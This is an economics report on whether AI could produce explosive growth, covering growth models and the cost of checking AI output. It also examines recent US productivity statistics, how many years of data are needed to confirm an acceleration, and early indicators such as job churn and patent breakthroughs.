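Models of explosive growth disagree most about how many tasks AI must take over first. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* summarises work by Tom Davidson, Korinek and others on automating research. In their model, AI has to do only 8 per cent of tasks to double long-run growth and 13 per cent to make it explode, but the model sets σ at 1, which rules out bottlenecks. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that in the GATE model, growth may pass 20 per cent once AI does 30 per cent of tasks, while growth above 30 per cent requires AI to do 50 to 70 per cent of tasks.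 Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, thinks faster growth requires AI to remove the vast majority of what he calls weak links, the tasks that hold back the rest.

Korinek, who has worked on both sides of this range, led Anthropic's scenarios, in which faster research adds well under 1 per cent to output per hour by 2030 because laboratories still depend on physical work. His team thinks this is probably too low, since their model leaves out part of the feedback between research and automation. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* estimates that automating all research and nothing else would probably add at least a few percentage points a year to growth. Added to the baseline of 1.5 per cent, that would comfortably beat the 1920–1970 pace, so even part of this effect could matter for the comparison.

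### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas accept that a textbook model can produce a growth explosion. They doubt one will happen in the next 10 to 15 years, which they think would require five assumptions to hold at the same time.

The most demanding assumption is that AI takes over work quickly in every part of the economy. In Jones and Tonetti's two simulations, machines at first take over 1.7 or 4 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year. Even at 4 per cent, people would still be doing half of today's human tasks 17 years later, and slow adoption would make this take longer. Moll and Imas add that an AI system that writes excellent code cannot fill a shortage of plumbers, whereas a million new workers arriving in a country could go wherever the economy is short of people.

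A forecast of faster growth also assumes that people will keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates. GDP growth is roughly the average growth of each part of the economy, weighted by its share of spending. If AI made the output of a third of the economy grow by 30 per cent a year, that would add 10 percentage points to GDP growth. If falling prices then cut that part's share of spending from a third to a twentieth, the same 30 per cent growth would add only 1.5 points. Moll and Imas expect spending to shift towards messy jobs that are hard to automate, services people want from another person, and goods that need scarce physical inputs such as land, which AI cannot make more of.

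Faster growth requires people to buy the extra output and firms to invest in producing it. Demand could fall short if AI moved income from workers, who spend most of it, to owners, who spend a smaller share. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 per cent by 2030, but their model doesn't include the effect of lost jobs on spending, so its 15 per cent growth assumes that demand keeps up. On the other hand, wages outside mental work end up 34 per cent higher than they would be without AI, so many households would have more to spend. Weak demand seems more likely to delay a boom than to prevent one.

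Moll and Imas also require that AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the gain. Jones gives the example of someone using an AI with superhuman programming skill to hack the financial system. Bottlenecks increase the potential damage. With σ at 0.3, an unlimited supply of something that takes 2 per cent of spending, such as electricity, raises output by less than 1 per cent. Losing half the original supply cuts output by about 3 per cent, and losing nine-tenths cuts it by half, at least until people find substitutes.

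Their last assumption is that AI automates research and so makes technology advance explosively. Trammell and Korinek's survey suggests this may not be strictly necessary, because machines that do all the work and build more machines could be enough. But full automation within 15 years is hard to imagine without much faster research.

Double-digit growth needs five things at once, and multiplying their separate chances understates how likely that is, because the five are related. If each had an 80 per cent chance, multiplying would put the chance of all five at about a third. The true chance would be higher, because AI good enough to automate research would probably also automate other work faster and help defend computer systems.

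Moll has bet money on his view. Under the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he and Andrew Ho win unless inflation-adjusted American GDP per person grows by at least 15 per cent in a single year by the end of 2033. Growth is measured from the previous peak, so recovery from a slump does not count. Moll and Ho staked $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. At those odds, the fast-growth side should expect to profit if the chance of such a year is above 20 per cent.

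### The cost of checking AI's work

Frey expects checking AI's work to become a bottleneck. AI can be wrong in ways that look right, whereas spreadsheets did not make up arithmetic and search engines did not invent their sources. An expert therefore has to check AI's work wherever mistakes matter. Frey calls this the verification tax. If a lawyer needs ten hours to write a brief and AI drafts it in minutes, the lawyer saves about six hours if checking takes four. If the lawyer has to reread every case and rebuild the argument, checking may take nine hours and save only about one.

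Frey contrasts two experiments. In one, AI raised the output of customer-support staff answering standard questions, where good answers were easy to judge, by about 14 per cent on average and by much more for beginners. In the other, experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects took about 19 per cent longer with AI, largely because they spent time prompting it, waiting for it and correcting it. The second trial tested tools from early 2025, so it is poor evidence about today's agents, but it does show that people can lose time on a tool that produces good-looking work.

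He also describes an emergency court filing by the New York law firm Sullivan & Cromwell in 2026 that contained invented citations, which opposing lawyers found before the firm did. A program could have looked up each citation in seconds, so the case does not show that checking has to be slow. Checking is hardest when no quick test exists, as with a medical diagnosis or a business strategy. Frey's more serious worry is that if firms hire fewer junior lawyers and analysts because AI writes the first drafts, they may later lack experts who can tell a good draft from a bad one.

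The verification tax lowers the cost saving in the task-based sum, but the total need not be small. If checking took 40 per cent of the time a job used to take, AI would still save 60 per cent, and using it on about 27 per cent of the economy's tasks would match the benchmark. Frey's argument is strongest against forecasts that assume AI's output is ready to use.

### Replies from those who expect faster growth

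The blog post *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) argues that Jones and Tonetti's model could have been written ten years ago and contains little specific to AI. It suggests several changes, most of which would speed up growth.

One way to test the forecast is to let inventors choose what to work on. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a new idea improves machines across all tasks in a fixed pattern. In practice, the more a bottleneck costs, the more companies can earn by removing it, so if construction became the main brake on growth, they would rush to develop construction robots. But the same incentive existed throughout the twentieth century, and teaching and nursing still need about as many people as they used to.

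Another is to add "digital workers", AI systems that do a person's job and that companies can copy by buying more computing power. In models with bottlenecks, the slow growth of human labour holds back output, and labour that companies could copy would remove that limit. This would answer the economists' objection if the digital workers can do the scarce tasks, since adding AI programmers wouldn't relieve a shortage of electricians.

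AI might also help people with bottleneck tasks it cannot take over. Jones and Tonetti assume that either a machine or a person does each task. But an electrician can photograph a fault and have AI identify it, and a nurse can spend more time with patients if AI writes up the notes. These gains don't depend on robots or full automation, so they are the most likely to arrive soon. They are also limited, because the electrician still has to do the wiring.

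The blog post also argues that the numbers governing research may change. AI could make it easier for scientists to find and combine earlier work, so that past discoveries help new ones more than they used to. Economists who estimate these numbers from the past forty years would miss such a change until after it happened.

Others accept the models but disagree about dates. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in the fastest scenario Jones considers, mainly because it assumes earlier automation.

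Most of these replies depend on what AI can do in the physical world. Even if mental work became free, the one-time gain would be 19 to 50 per cent under the elasticities economists use most, or more if displaced workers found other productive jobs. At Moll and Imas's growth rate of 10 per cent a year, a 50 per cent gain would take little more than four years. Double-digit growth through the 2030s would therefore need robots that could do much of the building, repairing and caring.

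## Reading current productivity statistics

American output per hour has grown faster since the middle of 2022 than it did in the 2010s, but more slowly than it did between 1920 and 1970. It is hard to tell whether AI has contributed, because firms can also get more from each hour by buying equipment, working their staff harder or employing more experienced people. So far, analysts who account for these other causes have found little remaining growth that could be due to AI.

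### The headline figure and the trend

In November 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that nonfarm business productivity had grown 2.1 per cent over the year to the third quarter (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). On 8 December, after a large upward revision to GDP, the bureau raised the figure to 2.4 per cent, according to Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026).

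Newspapers usually lead with a different number, the latest quarter's growth at an annualised rate, meaning the growth that would result if the quarter's pace lasted a year. For the third quarter it was 4.9 per cent, so an hour's work produced about 1.2 per cent more than in the quarter before. Annualised rates swing widely, and those for the previous three quarters were 2.1 per cent, 0.8 per cent (Sethi, in *Productivity*) and 1.8 per cent (Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*). The four rates average 2.4 per cent, and about half of the year's growth came in the third quarter.

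A trend over several years is a better guide. In his paper for the Economic Innovation Group, Chad Syverson puts productivity growth at about 2.2 per cent a year since mid-2022, compared with 1.5 per cent in the 2010s. If that difference lasted a decade, GDP per person would be 7 per cent higher.

He starts in mid-2022 because output per hour jumped early in the pandemic and then fell back, and he thinks most of that movement was spurious. When restaurants and hotels closed, for instance, many people with low output per hour dropped out of the average. Starting at the bottom of a dip can exaggerate later growth, but that doesn't seem to have happened here. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) gets 2.2 per cent a year for the whole business cycle, which began at the end of 2019.

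The size of the acceleration depends more on the period used for comparison. In *AI, Productivity, and Rates* (2026), the economics writer Matthew Klein finds productivity growth of about 2 per cent over the year to the second quarter of 2026, only slightly above the trend from 2004 to 2019. His baseline includes the end of the computer boom, which Syverson's leaves out.

The timing is evidence against AI as the original cause of the pickup in productivity growth. Syverson points out that growth picked up while AI investment was still tiny relative to the economy, and at about the time more Americans were changing jobs and starting businesses. Carollo and colleagues also think the pickup mostly reflects factors that predate generative AI. Neither rules out that AI has contributed since then.

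### Working people and machines harder

When a restaurant is busier than usual, the same waiters serve more tables in the same hours, so output per hour rises without any new invention. Utilisation adjustment removes this effect. Economists don't observe effort directly, so they infer it, largely from changes in the length of the working week.

The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes the standard American TFP series. In the August 2026 update of its *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), TFP rose 1.1 per cent over the four quarters to mid-2026 but fell 0.42 per cent after the utilisation adjustment. The table splits the growth in output per hour over those quarters into its components. The capital row assumes, as before, that capital earns 0.3 of national income, and the workforce row is the remainder.

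| Source of growth, year to the second quarter of 2026 | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| People and machines working harder | 1.51 |
| More capital per hour | 0.78 |
| More skilled or experienced workforce | 0.17 |
| TFP after utilisation adjustment | −0.42 |
| Output per hour, business sector | 2.04 |

Without the extra effort, output per hour would have grown by only about half a per cent. Effort cannot keep rising by 1.5 per cent a year, so if the estimate is right, most of that year's growth was temporary.

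The estimate is noisy, however. Adjusted TFP grew at an annualised rate of 2.35 per cent in the third quarter of 2025 and shrank at a rate of 2.19 per cent three quarters later. Technology does not get worse that quickly, so some of the fall must come from errors in measuring output, hours or effort. Still, successive yearly readings have both been close to zero. In May 2026 Frey cited growth of 0.2 per cent, apparently from this series, and the reading for the year to the first quarter was 0.07 per cent.

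An average over several years smooths out much of the noise. In *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (2026), Huiyu Li of the San Francisco Fed found that output per hour in the business sector grew by 2.5 per cent a year between early 2023 and mid-2026. More capital and higher utilisation accounted for 1.3 points of that, nearly double their contribution between 2005 and 2022. TFP accounted for 0.7 points, up from 0.5 in 2005–22 but far below the 2 points during the computer boom.

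By Li's figures, TFP accounts for little more than a quarter of recent growth, down from two-thirds between 1920 and 1970, so headline growth has come much closer to its benchmark than TFP growth has. The J-curve is a reason for caution, since it would hold measured TFP down while firms adopt AI.

### Data centres and capital per hour

AI can raise output per hour before anyone uses it well, because companies are buying so much equipment for it. A data centre contains billions of dollars' worth of chips and employs few people, so the computing it sells adds a great deal to output but few hours of work. In growth accounting, this gain counts as capital deepening.

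Capital per hour can also rise because hours grow slowly. Economist Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reports in *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* that capital grew more slowly through 2025 than in 2013–19. This may still be consistent with Li, because growth in labour input also dropped by about 1.3 percentage points a year. Capital per hour could therefore rise even without a surge in total capital. The San Francisco series does show total capital growing slightly faster in the second quarter of 2026, at 3.2 per cent instead of 2.9.

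Growth from capital deepening counts towards the benchmark because the 2.82 per cent growth of 1920 to 1970 also included it. But it lasts only while capital per hour keeps rising. If companies held data centre spending at today's level, a growing share of it would go on replacing worn-out chips, and the contribution to growth would fade.

The national accounts don't show the size of AI's contribution because they have no line for AI. Highfill and Samuels (2026) of the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the accounts, make this point in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts* and estimate AI's effects indirectly from industry data. In their baseline model, AI raises productivity and goes with a shift towards younger and less educated workers.

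### Who is at work

Suppose a law office has one junior who handles two cases a day and one senior who handles four, an average of three. If the junior leaves and isn't replaced, the average rises to four, although the senior works no faster. Growth accounting attributes this gain to labour quality instead of TFP.

By subtraction, this effect supplied about half a point of the 2.5 per cent in Li's figures. AI could be part of the reason. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports Erik Brynjolfsson's finding that AI hit entry-level workers hardest, especially those aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations. If AI does the junior's two cases, the office still handles six a day, but with one person. The accounts would then record the rise from three to four cases per worker as a better workforce, and only the rise from four to six as other growth.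 So the standard correction for composition may remove some of AI's effect along with the distortion.

### Revisions

Klein explains that statisticians estimate output per hour from spending in current dollars, prices and hours worked. They revise all three as better information arrives. In March 2025, Marketplace reported productivity growth of 2.7 per cent for 2024, and a year later the official figure was 3.0. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) first put annualised growth in the second quarter of 2026 at 1.4 per cent, and the estimate is now 2.1. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported the first estimate for that quarter, and the December estimate was 1.3 points higher.

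Revisions to a run of years matter more than revisions to single quarters. In March 2026 the bureau cut its estimates of hours worked from the second quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025 and left output unchanged. This raised estimated productivity growth over the current business cycle from 2.0 to 2.2 per cent a year. The 0.2-point increase is more than a quarter of the gap between the recent trend and the pace of the 2010s.

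The next correction could instead lower measured productivity growth. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* describes a problem with the state unemployment insurance records that statisticians use to correct job counts from the monthly employer survey. Employers include unauthorised immigrants in the headcounts they report to the survey, but the insurance records, which require a name and a Social Security number, omit those workers. If the number missing grew during 2024 and 2025, the correction removed hours that people really worked, and output per hour looks higher than it is. An error that reached 1 per cent of hours over two years would add half a percentage point a year to measured growth for those two years. Nobody has established how large the error is.

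### Do industries that use more AI grow faster?

Comparing industries avoids some of these problems, because an error in the national total affects every industry to some degree. If AI caused the acceleration, productivity growth should have increased most in the industries that use AI most.

Syverson calculated each sector's contribution to national productivity growth by multiplying the sector's productivity growth by its share of total hours. He then compared the change in that contribution between 2007–19 and 2019–25 with the share of the sector's firms that used AI in 2025. Information, finance and professional services used AI the most, and mining, construction and hospitality the least. Sectors with more AI tended to speed up more, but the link was weak enough that chance could have produced it.

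Retail weakens the link between AI use and faster productivity growth more than any other sector, because its productivity accelerated sharply although few retailers use AI. Leaving retail out more than doubles the correlation and makes chance a much less likely explanation. Syverson admits that this is "thin statistical ice". Dropping the sector that fits a pattern worst will nearly always make the pattern look stronger. Retail productivity could also have improved for other reasons, such as the growth of online orders.

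Other economists who ran similar tests got results that range from a weak link to none:

- Economists at the Kansas City Fed (Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*) found that industries with more AI grew faster, but that AI use explained little of the change in national growth. A few industries accounted for most of the gains.
- Li found that professional services contributed more than before the pandemic, while information, finance and education did not, although all four use AI heavily.
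- Luck tried six measures of exposure to AI, including one built from about two million conversations with Claude. None of them predicted which industries' productivity accelerated up to 2024.

The FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) finds that output per hour in this sector, which includes software and publishing, has grown much faster than usual since generative AI appeared, and much faster than in the economy as a whole. Li finds no rise in the sector's contribution to national growth. Both can be right because the sector is small. If a sector accounts for 2 per cent of the country's hours, its annual productivity growth would have to rise by 10 percentage points to add 0.2 points to national growth.

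These tests have so far mostly covered years when people used AI as a chatbot. Luck's industry figures stop in 2024, before firms began handing whole jobs to agents. His results are good evidence that AI did not start the acceleration, but they provide very little evidence about 2026.

### Has the take-off begun?

In February 2026 Brynjolfsson argued in the *Financial Times* that the American economy was moving from investing in AI to a "harvest phase", the upward part of the J-curve. Officials had just cut their estimate of the jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while the economy had kept growing at a healthy pace. He estimated that productivity had grown by about 2.7 per cent in 2025, nearly double its average over the previous decade. He also described a small group of firms that use AI agents to do weeks of work in hours. He added that confirming a new trend would take several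 more periods of growth.

The official figure for 2025 turned out lower, at 2.1 per cent on average, or 2.5 per cent from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. Both are above the 2010s rate, so the lower figure weakens the argument but does not refute it.

Luck attributes the same facts to labour hoarding. Firms kept more staff than they needed in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to return sooner than it did. From 2022 they let the surplus go or hired very little, so hours stagnated while output kept growing at its old pace. To test this, he estimated how much labour each industry had hoarded. Growth in hours later slowed most in the industries that had hoarded the most, and this held when he controlled for each AI measure.

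He also argues that the pattern resembles the recovery after 2009, not the 1990s. Between 1995 and 2000 output grew by about 5 per cent a year, well above its usual 3 per cent, while firms were still adding hours. This time output has not accelerated.

The comparison with the 1990s is weaker than the evidence on hoarding. The labour force grew quickly then and barely grows now, so the same growth in output per hour now produces slower output growth. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, hours rose by 0.2 per cent and output by 2.5 per cent (Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity up 2.2 percent from second quarter 2025 to second quarter 2026* (2026)), although Luck writes that hours are falling. Li notes that the supply of workers has slowed along with demand for them, which has kept unemployment close to 4 per cent. Hours can therefore stagnate even if no firm is shedding surplus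 staff.

Labour hoarding can also raise productivity only until firms have used up their surplus labour. Four or five years after the pandemic, each further year of productivity growth above 2 per cent makes it a less convincing explanation. Brynjolfsson's explanation implies that measured TFP should grow unusually fast on the upward part of the J-curve, but adjusted TFP fell in the year to mid-2026. For now, that fall is a better reason than labour hoarding to doubt that the harvest phase has begun, though a few quarters of strong TFP growth would remove it.

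### Who receives the gains

Faster growth in output per hour raises most people's incomes only if pay keeps up. The usual check is labour's share, the part of output that goes to workers as pay and benefits. Sethi quotes a Bloomberg report that this share fell to 54.1 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, the lowest on record.

Labour's share falls when firms' prices rise faster than their labour cost per unit of output. In the year to the third quarter, labour cost per unit rose by 1.8 per cent. Over the summer, consumer prices excluding food and energy were rising by about 3.3 per cent a year. If firms' prices rose at that rate, labour's share would have fallen by about another 0.8 points over the year.

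Workers' pay per hour rose by about 4.2 per cent over the same year, the sum of the 2.4 per cent rise in output per hour and the 1.8 per cent rise in labour cost per unit of output. Consumer prices including food and energy rose 3.7 per cent, so an hour's pay bought only about half a per cent more, while output per hour grew nearly five times as fast.

AI may not be the reason labour's share has fallen. Energy costs pushed up prices in 2026, and profits often rise at the expense of pay when prices rise faster than agreed wages. If that is the cause, labour's share should recover when inflation falls. If the share keeps falling for years while productivity grows, the gains are going mainly to the owners of capital, as in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues.

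### How many years it takes to be sure

Even perfect statistics would leave the question open for a while, because growth varies a good deal from one year to the next. The standard error shows how far an average over *n* years is likely to be from the underlying rate:

*standard error = s ÷ √n*

Here *s* is the standard deviation, the typical distance of a single year's growth from the average. By the usual convention, an average differs convincingly from an old rate when the gap between them is at least two standard errors. Rearranging the formula gives the number of years needed:

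*n = (2 × s ÷ gap)²*

If *s* is 1.5 percentage points, a rough figure for the United States when recessions and recoveries are included, distinguishing growth of 2.2 per cent from 1.5 per cent takes (2 × 1.5 ÷ 0.7)², or about 18 years. This calculation assumes that years are independent of each other, that growth is equally variable throughout, and that 1.5 per cent is exactly the right baseline.

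Productivity growth has varied less recently, but three years are far too few to show how variable it is. The CME Group lists growth of 2.0 per cent in 2023 and 3.0 per cent in 2024, and the latest figure for 2025 is 2.1 per cent. Their standard deviation is only 0.55 percentage points. If that were reliable, the wait for convincing evidence of an acceleration would fall to two and a half years, and the evidence would already be convincing. With so small a sample, however, statisticians use a margin of 4.3 standard errors instead of two, and the underlying rate could then be anywhere from 1.0 to 3.7 per cent.

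Quarterly figures give another estimate of *s*. The five annualised rates from the third quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026 run from 0.8 to 5.2 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 2 points. Averaging four independent quarters halves the standard deviation, so *s* for a year would be about 1 point. The last column of the table uses a stricter standard, an 80 per cent chance of detection. After 18 years, growth of 2.2 per cent would pass the two-error test only about half the time, and reaching an 80 per cent chance takes twice as long.

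| Underlying growth, compared with 1.5% | Years needed if *s* is 1.5 | Years needed if *s* is 1.0 | Years for an 80% chance of detection, if *s* is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2% | 18 | 8 | 36 |
| 2.82% | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| 5% | 1 | Less than 1 | Between 1 and 2 |

About four years have passed since mid-2022. With *s* at 1.5, the standard error of a four-year average is 0.75 percentage points, so the true rate behind Syverson's 2.2 per cent could be from about 0.7 to 3.7 per cent. That range includes the slow pace of the 2010s and the pace of 1920 to 1970, but not 5 per cent.

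The rate for the 2010s is a ten-year average with a standard error of nearly half a percentage point. Two standard errors are about 0.95 points, more than the 0.7-point gap between 1.5 and 2.2 per cent. An analyst who allowed for this error could never tell the two rates apart from the averages alone, however many years of new data arrived. But errors partly cancel when a bad year follows a good one, as happened in the pandemic, and this shortens the time needed to tell the rates apart. Removing changes in utilisation should shorten it too, if economists can measure them well enough.

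### What the late 1990s looked like at the time

The computer boom is now obvious in the data, but economists recognised it only after it was well under way. To see how it would have looked earlier, Hamza Abdelrahman and Andrew Foerster used a statistical model to estimate the probability that the economy is in a period of high productivity growth, with results in the San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026). Using data up to the end of 2025, the model gives a probability of 57 per cent from output per hour but only 21 per cent from utilisation-adjusted TFP.

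They then gave the model only the data up to 1997. Both probabilities were rising, and output per hour gave the stronger signal, but neither probability was close to certainty even though the boom had already begun. Forecasters at the time would have had a harder task, because the test uses revised figures, which give a clearer signal than the originals did.

Abdelrahman and Foerster take this as grounds for cautious optimism. Their result shows that a weak TFP reading today is compatible with a boom, but not that a boom is likely, because they replayed only an episode that ended in one. To judge how reliable the signal is, an economist would need to know how often output per hour has grown faster than TFP without a boom following. Adjusted TFP has also fallen since their data ended, which would probably lower the 21 per cent.

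Late recognition also causes mistakes at the end of a boom. In January 2004, when the productivity boom was widely recognized but almost over, Roger Ferguson, vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, told economists that productivity had grown by about 3 per cent a year since 1995, double its earlier pace (Ferguson (2004), in *Lessons from Past Productivity Booms*).

### Keeping score on the forecasts

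Robert Gordon forecast in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that output per hour would grow by 1.20 per cent a year between 2015 and 2040. His wager with Brynjolfsson is over whether productivity growth will average more than 1.8 per cent a year over the 2020s. Both the forecast and the wager can be roughly assessed using Luck's figure of 1.3 per cent a year up to 2019 and the official figure of 2.2 per cent for the current cycle, updated to the third quarter of 2026.

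| Prediction | Result so far | What would make it come true |
|---|---|---|
| Gordon: 1.20% a year, 2015–2040 | About 1.9% a year | Growth of about 0.7% a year until 2040 |
| Brynjolfsson: more than 1.8% a year, 2020–2029 | About 2.2% a year | Growth above about 0.9% a year until the end of 2029 |
| Moll and Ho: no year with 15% growth in GDP per person by the end of 2033 | GDP growth of about 2% | No such year in the time left |

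Gordon's forecast looks too low. It covers the whole economy, where output per hour usually grows a little more slowly than in business outside farming. Even with a 0.3-point allowance for this difference, growth would have to fall to about 0.9 per cent a year for his forecast to be right. Growth that slow is possible, since by his own measure it averaged 0.97 per cent from 2006 to 2016, but it would have to last 14 years.

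Brynjolfsson is well ahead in the wager. Gordon would win if growth averaged less than 0.9 per cent over the remaining three and a quarter years. With *s* at 1.5, the chance of that is a little less than one in four if the underlying rate returns to 1.5 per cent, and about one in eighteen if it stays at 2.2 per cent. A large revision to the data on hours worked could still change the result.

Brynjolfsson could win the $400 even if AI contributed little to productivity growth, because neither economist has to show what caused the growth. Much of his lead dates from before firms used generative AI widely. For example, the wager includes the productivity jump of 2020.

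The bet that Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho made against explosive growth is at the opposite extreme. American GDP grew by 2.1 per cent over the year to the second quarter of 2026, so a year of 15 per cent growth would be about seven times as fast. The difference would be obvious without a standard error, and revisions of the usual size would not affect the outcome. But the ordinary growth of 2026 is weak evidence of who will win, because the other side needs only one explosive year, which could come as late as 2033.

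## Choosing indicators that could move before GDP does

Output per hour varies so much from year to year that even a full return to the pace of 1920 to 1970 could take five to ten years to show convincingly. Forecasters who don't want to wait can look at the jobs people do, the inventions they patent, the speed of research and the interest that investors demand on long-term loans. An ideal indicator would have risen shortly before productivity growth did around 1920, stayed low when growth was slow, and been measured recently. None of the candidates meets all three conditions.

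### The mix of occupations

If a technology changes an economy quickly, people should move quickly from some kinds of work to others. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024), in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, measured this movement with American census records going back to 1880. They sorted jobs into 20 groups and added up the changes in each group's share of employment over a decade, counting rises and falls alike:

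*churn = sum of the absolute changes in each group's share of employment*

Between 2012 and 2022, sales jobs fell from 10.8 to 9.1 per cent of employment, which added 1.7 percentage points to churn. Business jobs rose from 4.4 to 5.8 per cent, which added another 1.4 points.

Churn was highest between 1940 and 1970. Farming's share of employment fell by more than 13 points over those years, and the share of transport jobs fell from 15 to 8 per cent as cars replaced railways. The calmest period was 1990 to 2017. *False Alarmism* (2017), by ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours faster innovation, counts jobs gained and lost instead of shares and shows a similar decline. By its measure, churn peaked at over 50 per cent of employment in 1850–70 and was about 10 per cent in the 15 years to 2015.

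The latest readings are much higher. Deming and colleagues found more churn between 2010 and 2022 than in any period since the 1970s, and slightly more when they extended the period to 2024. Jobs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics grew from 6.5 to nearly 10 per cent of employment. Retail lost 850,000 sales jobs in ten years, while the whole economy gained 19 million jobs.

Part of the increase comes from measuring longer periods, which give people more time to change jobs. The latest ones cover 12 and 14 years, while most of the earlier ones cover ten. The pandemic also moved many workers, and Deming and colleagues leave open whether those moves will last. A better test would be the decade from 2022 to 2032. If churn in that decade matched churn from 1940 to 1970, AI would be changing work about as fast as the great inventions did at their peak.

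Occupational churn is a poor early warning because occupations can take decades to disappear. ITIF notes that Otis developed the self-service lift in the 1920s, but the number of American lift operators kept rising until 1950, when it reached 114,473, and the job took until 1990 to almost disappear. Churn can also be high without fast productivity growth, as it was between 1880 and 1900, when people were leaving farms.

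Hiring responds sooner, since a firm can stop recruiting long before it lays anyone off. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP payroll records to track workers aged 22 to 25. Between November 2022 and June 2026, their employment fell by about 11 per cent in the occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 per cent in less exposed ones. Employment in the exposed group is therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace, compared with 15 per cent a year earlier. Experienced workers have no comparable gap. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau paper, similarly found initial declines of 5 percentage points in employment and 13 per cent in earnings among new graduates in the most exposed subjects.

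Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, and some of it appeared before generative AI was widely used. It is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys.

A widening gap would not prove that output per hour was rising much, even if AI caused all of the widening. Deming and colleagues cite automated checkouts, which Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call a "so-so" technology because they replace workers without making shops much more productive. The gap also has no historical benchmark, because nobody has equivalent payroll records for the 1920s.

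### The share of the economy that changes

Another way to judge the pace of change is to ask how much of the economy a technology transforms. The Berkeley economic historian Brad DeLong, in *All That Is Solid Melts into Air*, estimates that since 1870 about a fifth of the world economy has become five times as productive in every thirty-year period. The other four-fifths improved by about 25 per cent. Together they roughly double average productivity:

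*0.8 × 1.25 + 0.2 × 5 = 2*

The fifth that changes is different each time, though it overlaps with the last one. DeLong thinks this generation's fifth includes people who write and analyse for a living. He estimates that anyone in that fifth who keeps working in the old way ends up with about a quarter of the income they would have expected.

To match the great inventions, output per hour would have to grow by 2.82 per cent a year for thirty years, which would multiply it by about 2.3. By his formula, if most of the economy still improved by only 25 per cent, about 28 per cent of it would have to become five times as productive, instead of the usual 20 per cent. If AI transformed the usual 20 per cent in 15 years instead of thirty, growth would be about 4.4 per cent a year, which is within the range Moll and Imas consider a reasonable baseline.

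A forecaster could turn this into an indicator by adding up the shares of all industries whose output per hour grows by more than about 5 per cent a year. In the United States, retail productivity was growing by 4 to 5 per cent a year by 2024, just short of that pace. Productivity growth in the information sector has sped up, but the sector is small. Deming and colleagues suggest that online sellers have used an older kind of AI since the mid-2010s to recommend products and manage stock. If so, this may help explain why retail did not fit Syverson's comparison of AI use with productivity. Syverson measured AI use by the share of firms that use it, so a giant online seller counted as one firm.

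DeLong calls the estimate a draft. It covers the whole world, including many countries that were adopting technology Americans already had. The arithmetic also doesn't account for the shrinking share of spending that usually goes to fast-improving industries, so AI would have to transform more than 28 per cent of the economy to match the benchmark.

### Patents and breakthroughs

Patent counts are the simplest measure of invention, but they have been a poor guide to growth. Gordon points out that the number of patents issued in the United States rose by 27.9 per cent between 2006 and 2016, faster than in the previous decade and much faster than the average of 17.4 per cent per decade from 1956 to 1996. Yet output per hour grew by only 0.97 per cent a year between 2006 and 2016, about a third of its pace from 1920 to 1970. Earlier, patents per head were roughly flat from 1870 to 1930 and dipped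 between 1930 and 1980, even though that period includes most of the fastest productivity growth in American history.

Inventive activity alone proves little about growth. Inventors can be busier than ever while each invention matters less, and companies can file more patents for legal reasons without inventing more. A surge in AI patents, or in patents written with AI, would be weak evidence that the economy is about to speed up.

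Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, tried to separate the important patents from the rest by comparing the text of more than nine million of them, issued between 1840 and 2010. Their method has four steps:

1. Give each word in a patent more weight if the patent uses it often and earlier patents rarely used it. "Alternating current" counts for a lot in Nikola Tesla's motor patent of 1888, because hardly anyone had used the phrase before.
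2. Score how similar each pair of patents is, from 0 for no words in common to 1 for the same words in the same proportions.
3. Divide a patent's total similarity to patents filed in the next ten years by its similarity to those filed in the previous five. A high ratio means that the patent was new and that others followed it.
4. Adjust for the average in each year, and call the top tenth of all patents breakthroughs.

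In a test on about 250 famous inventions, the method ranked them above 74 per cent of all patents on average, while a ranking by citations put them above only 54 per cent. The method still misses some important inventions, such as Morse code and pasteurisation, which it put in the bottom fifth.

Breakthroughs per head came in three waves, from 1870 to 1880, from 1920 to 1935, and from 1985 onwards. A rise of one standard deviation in the index was associated with productivity growth 0.5 to 2 percentage points a year higher over the following ten years. But after the first wave, which included the telephone and electric light, output per hour did not speed up until about 1920. The second wave came at the start of the fifty years of fast growth, and the third brought a boom that lasted less than a decade.

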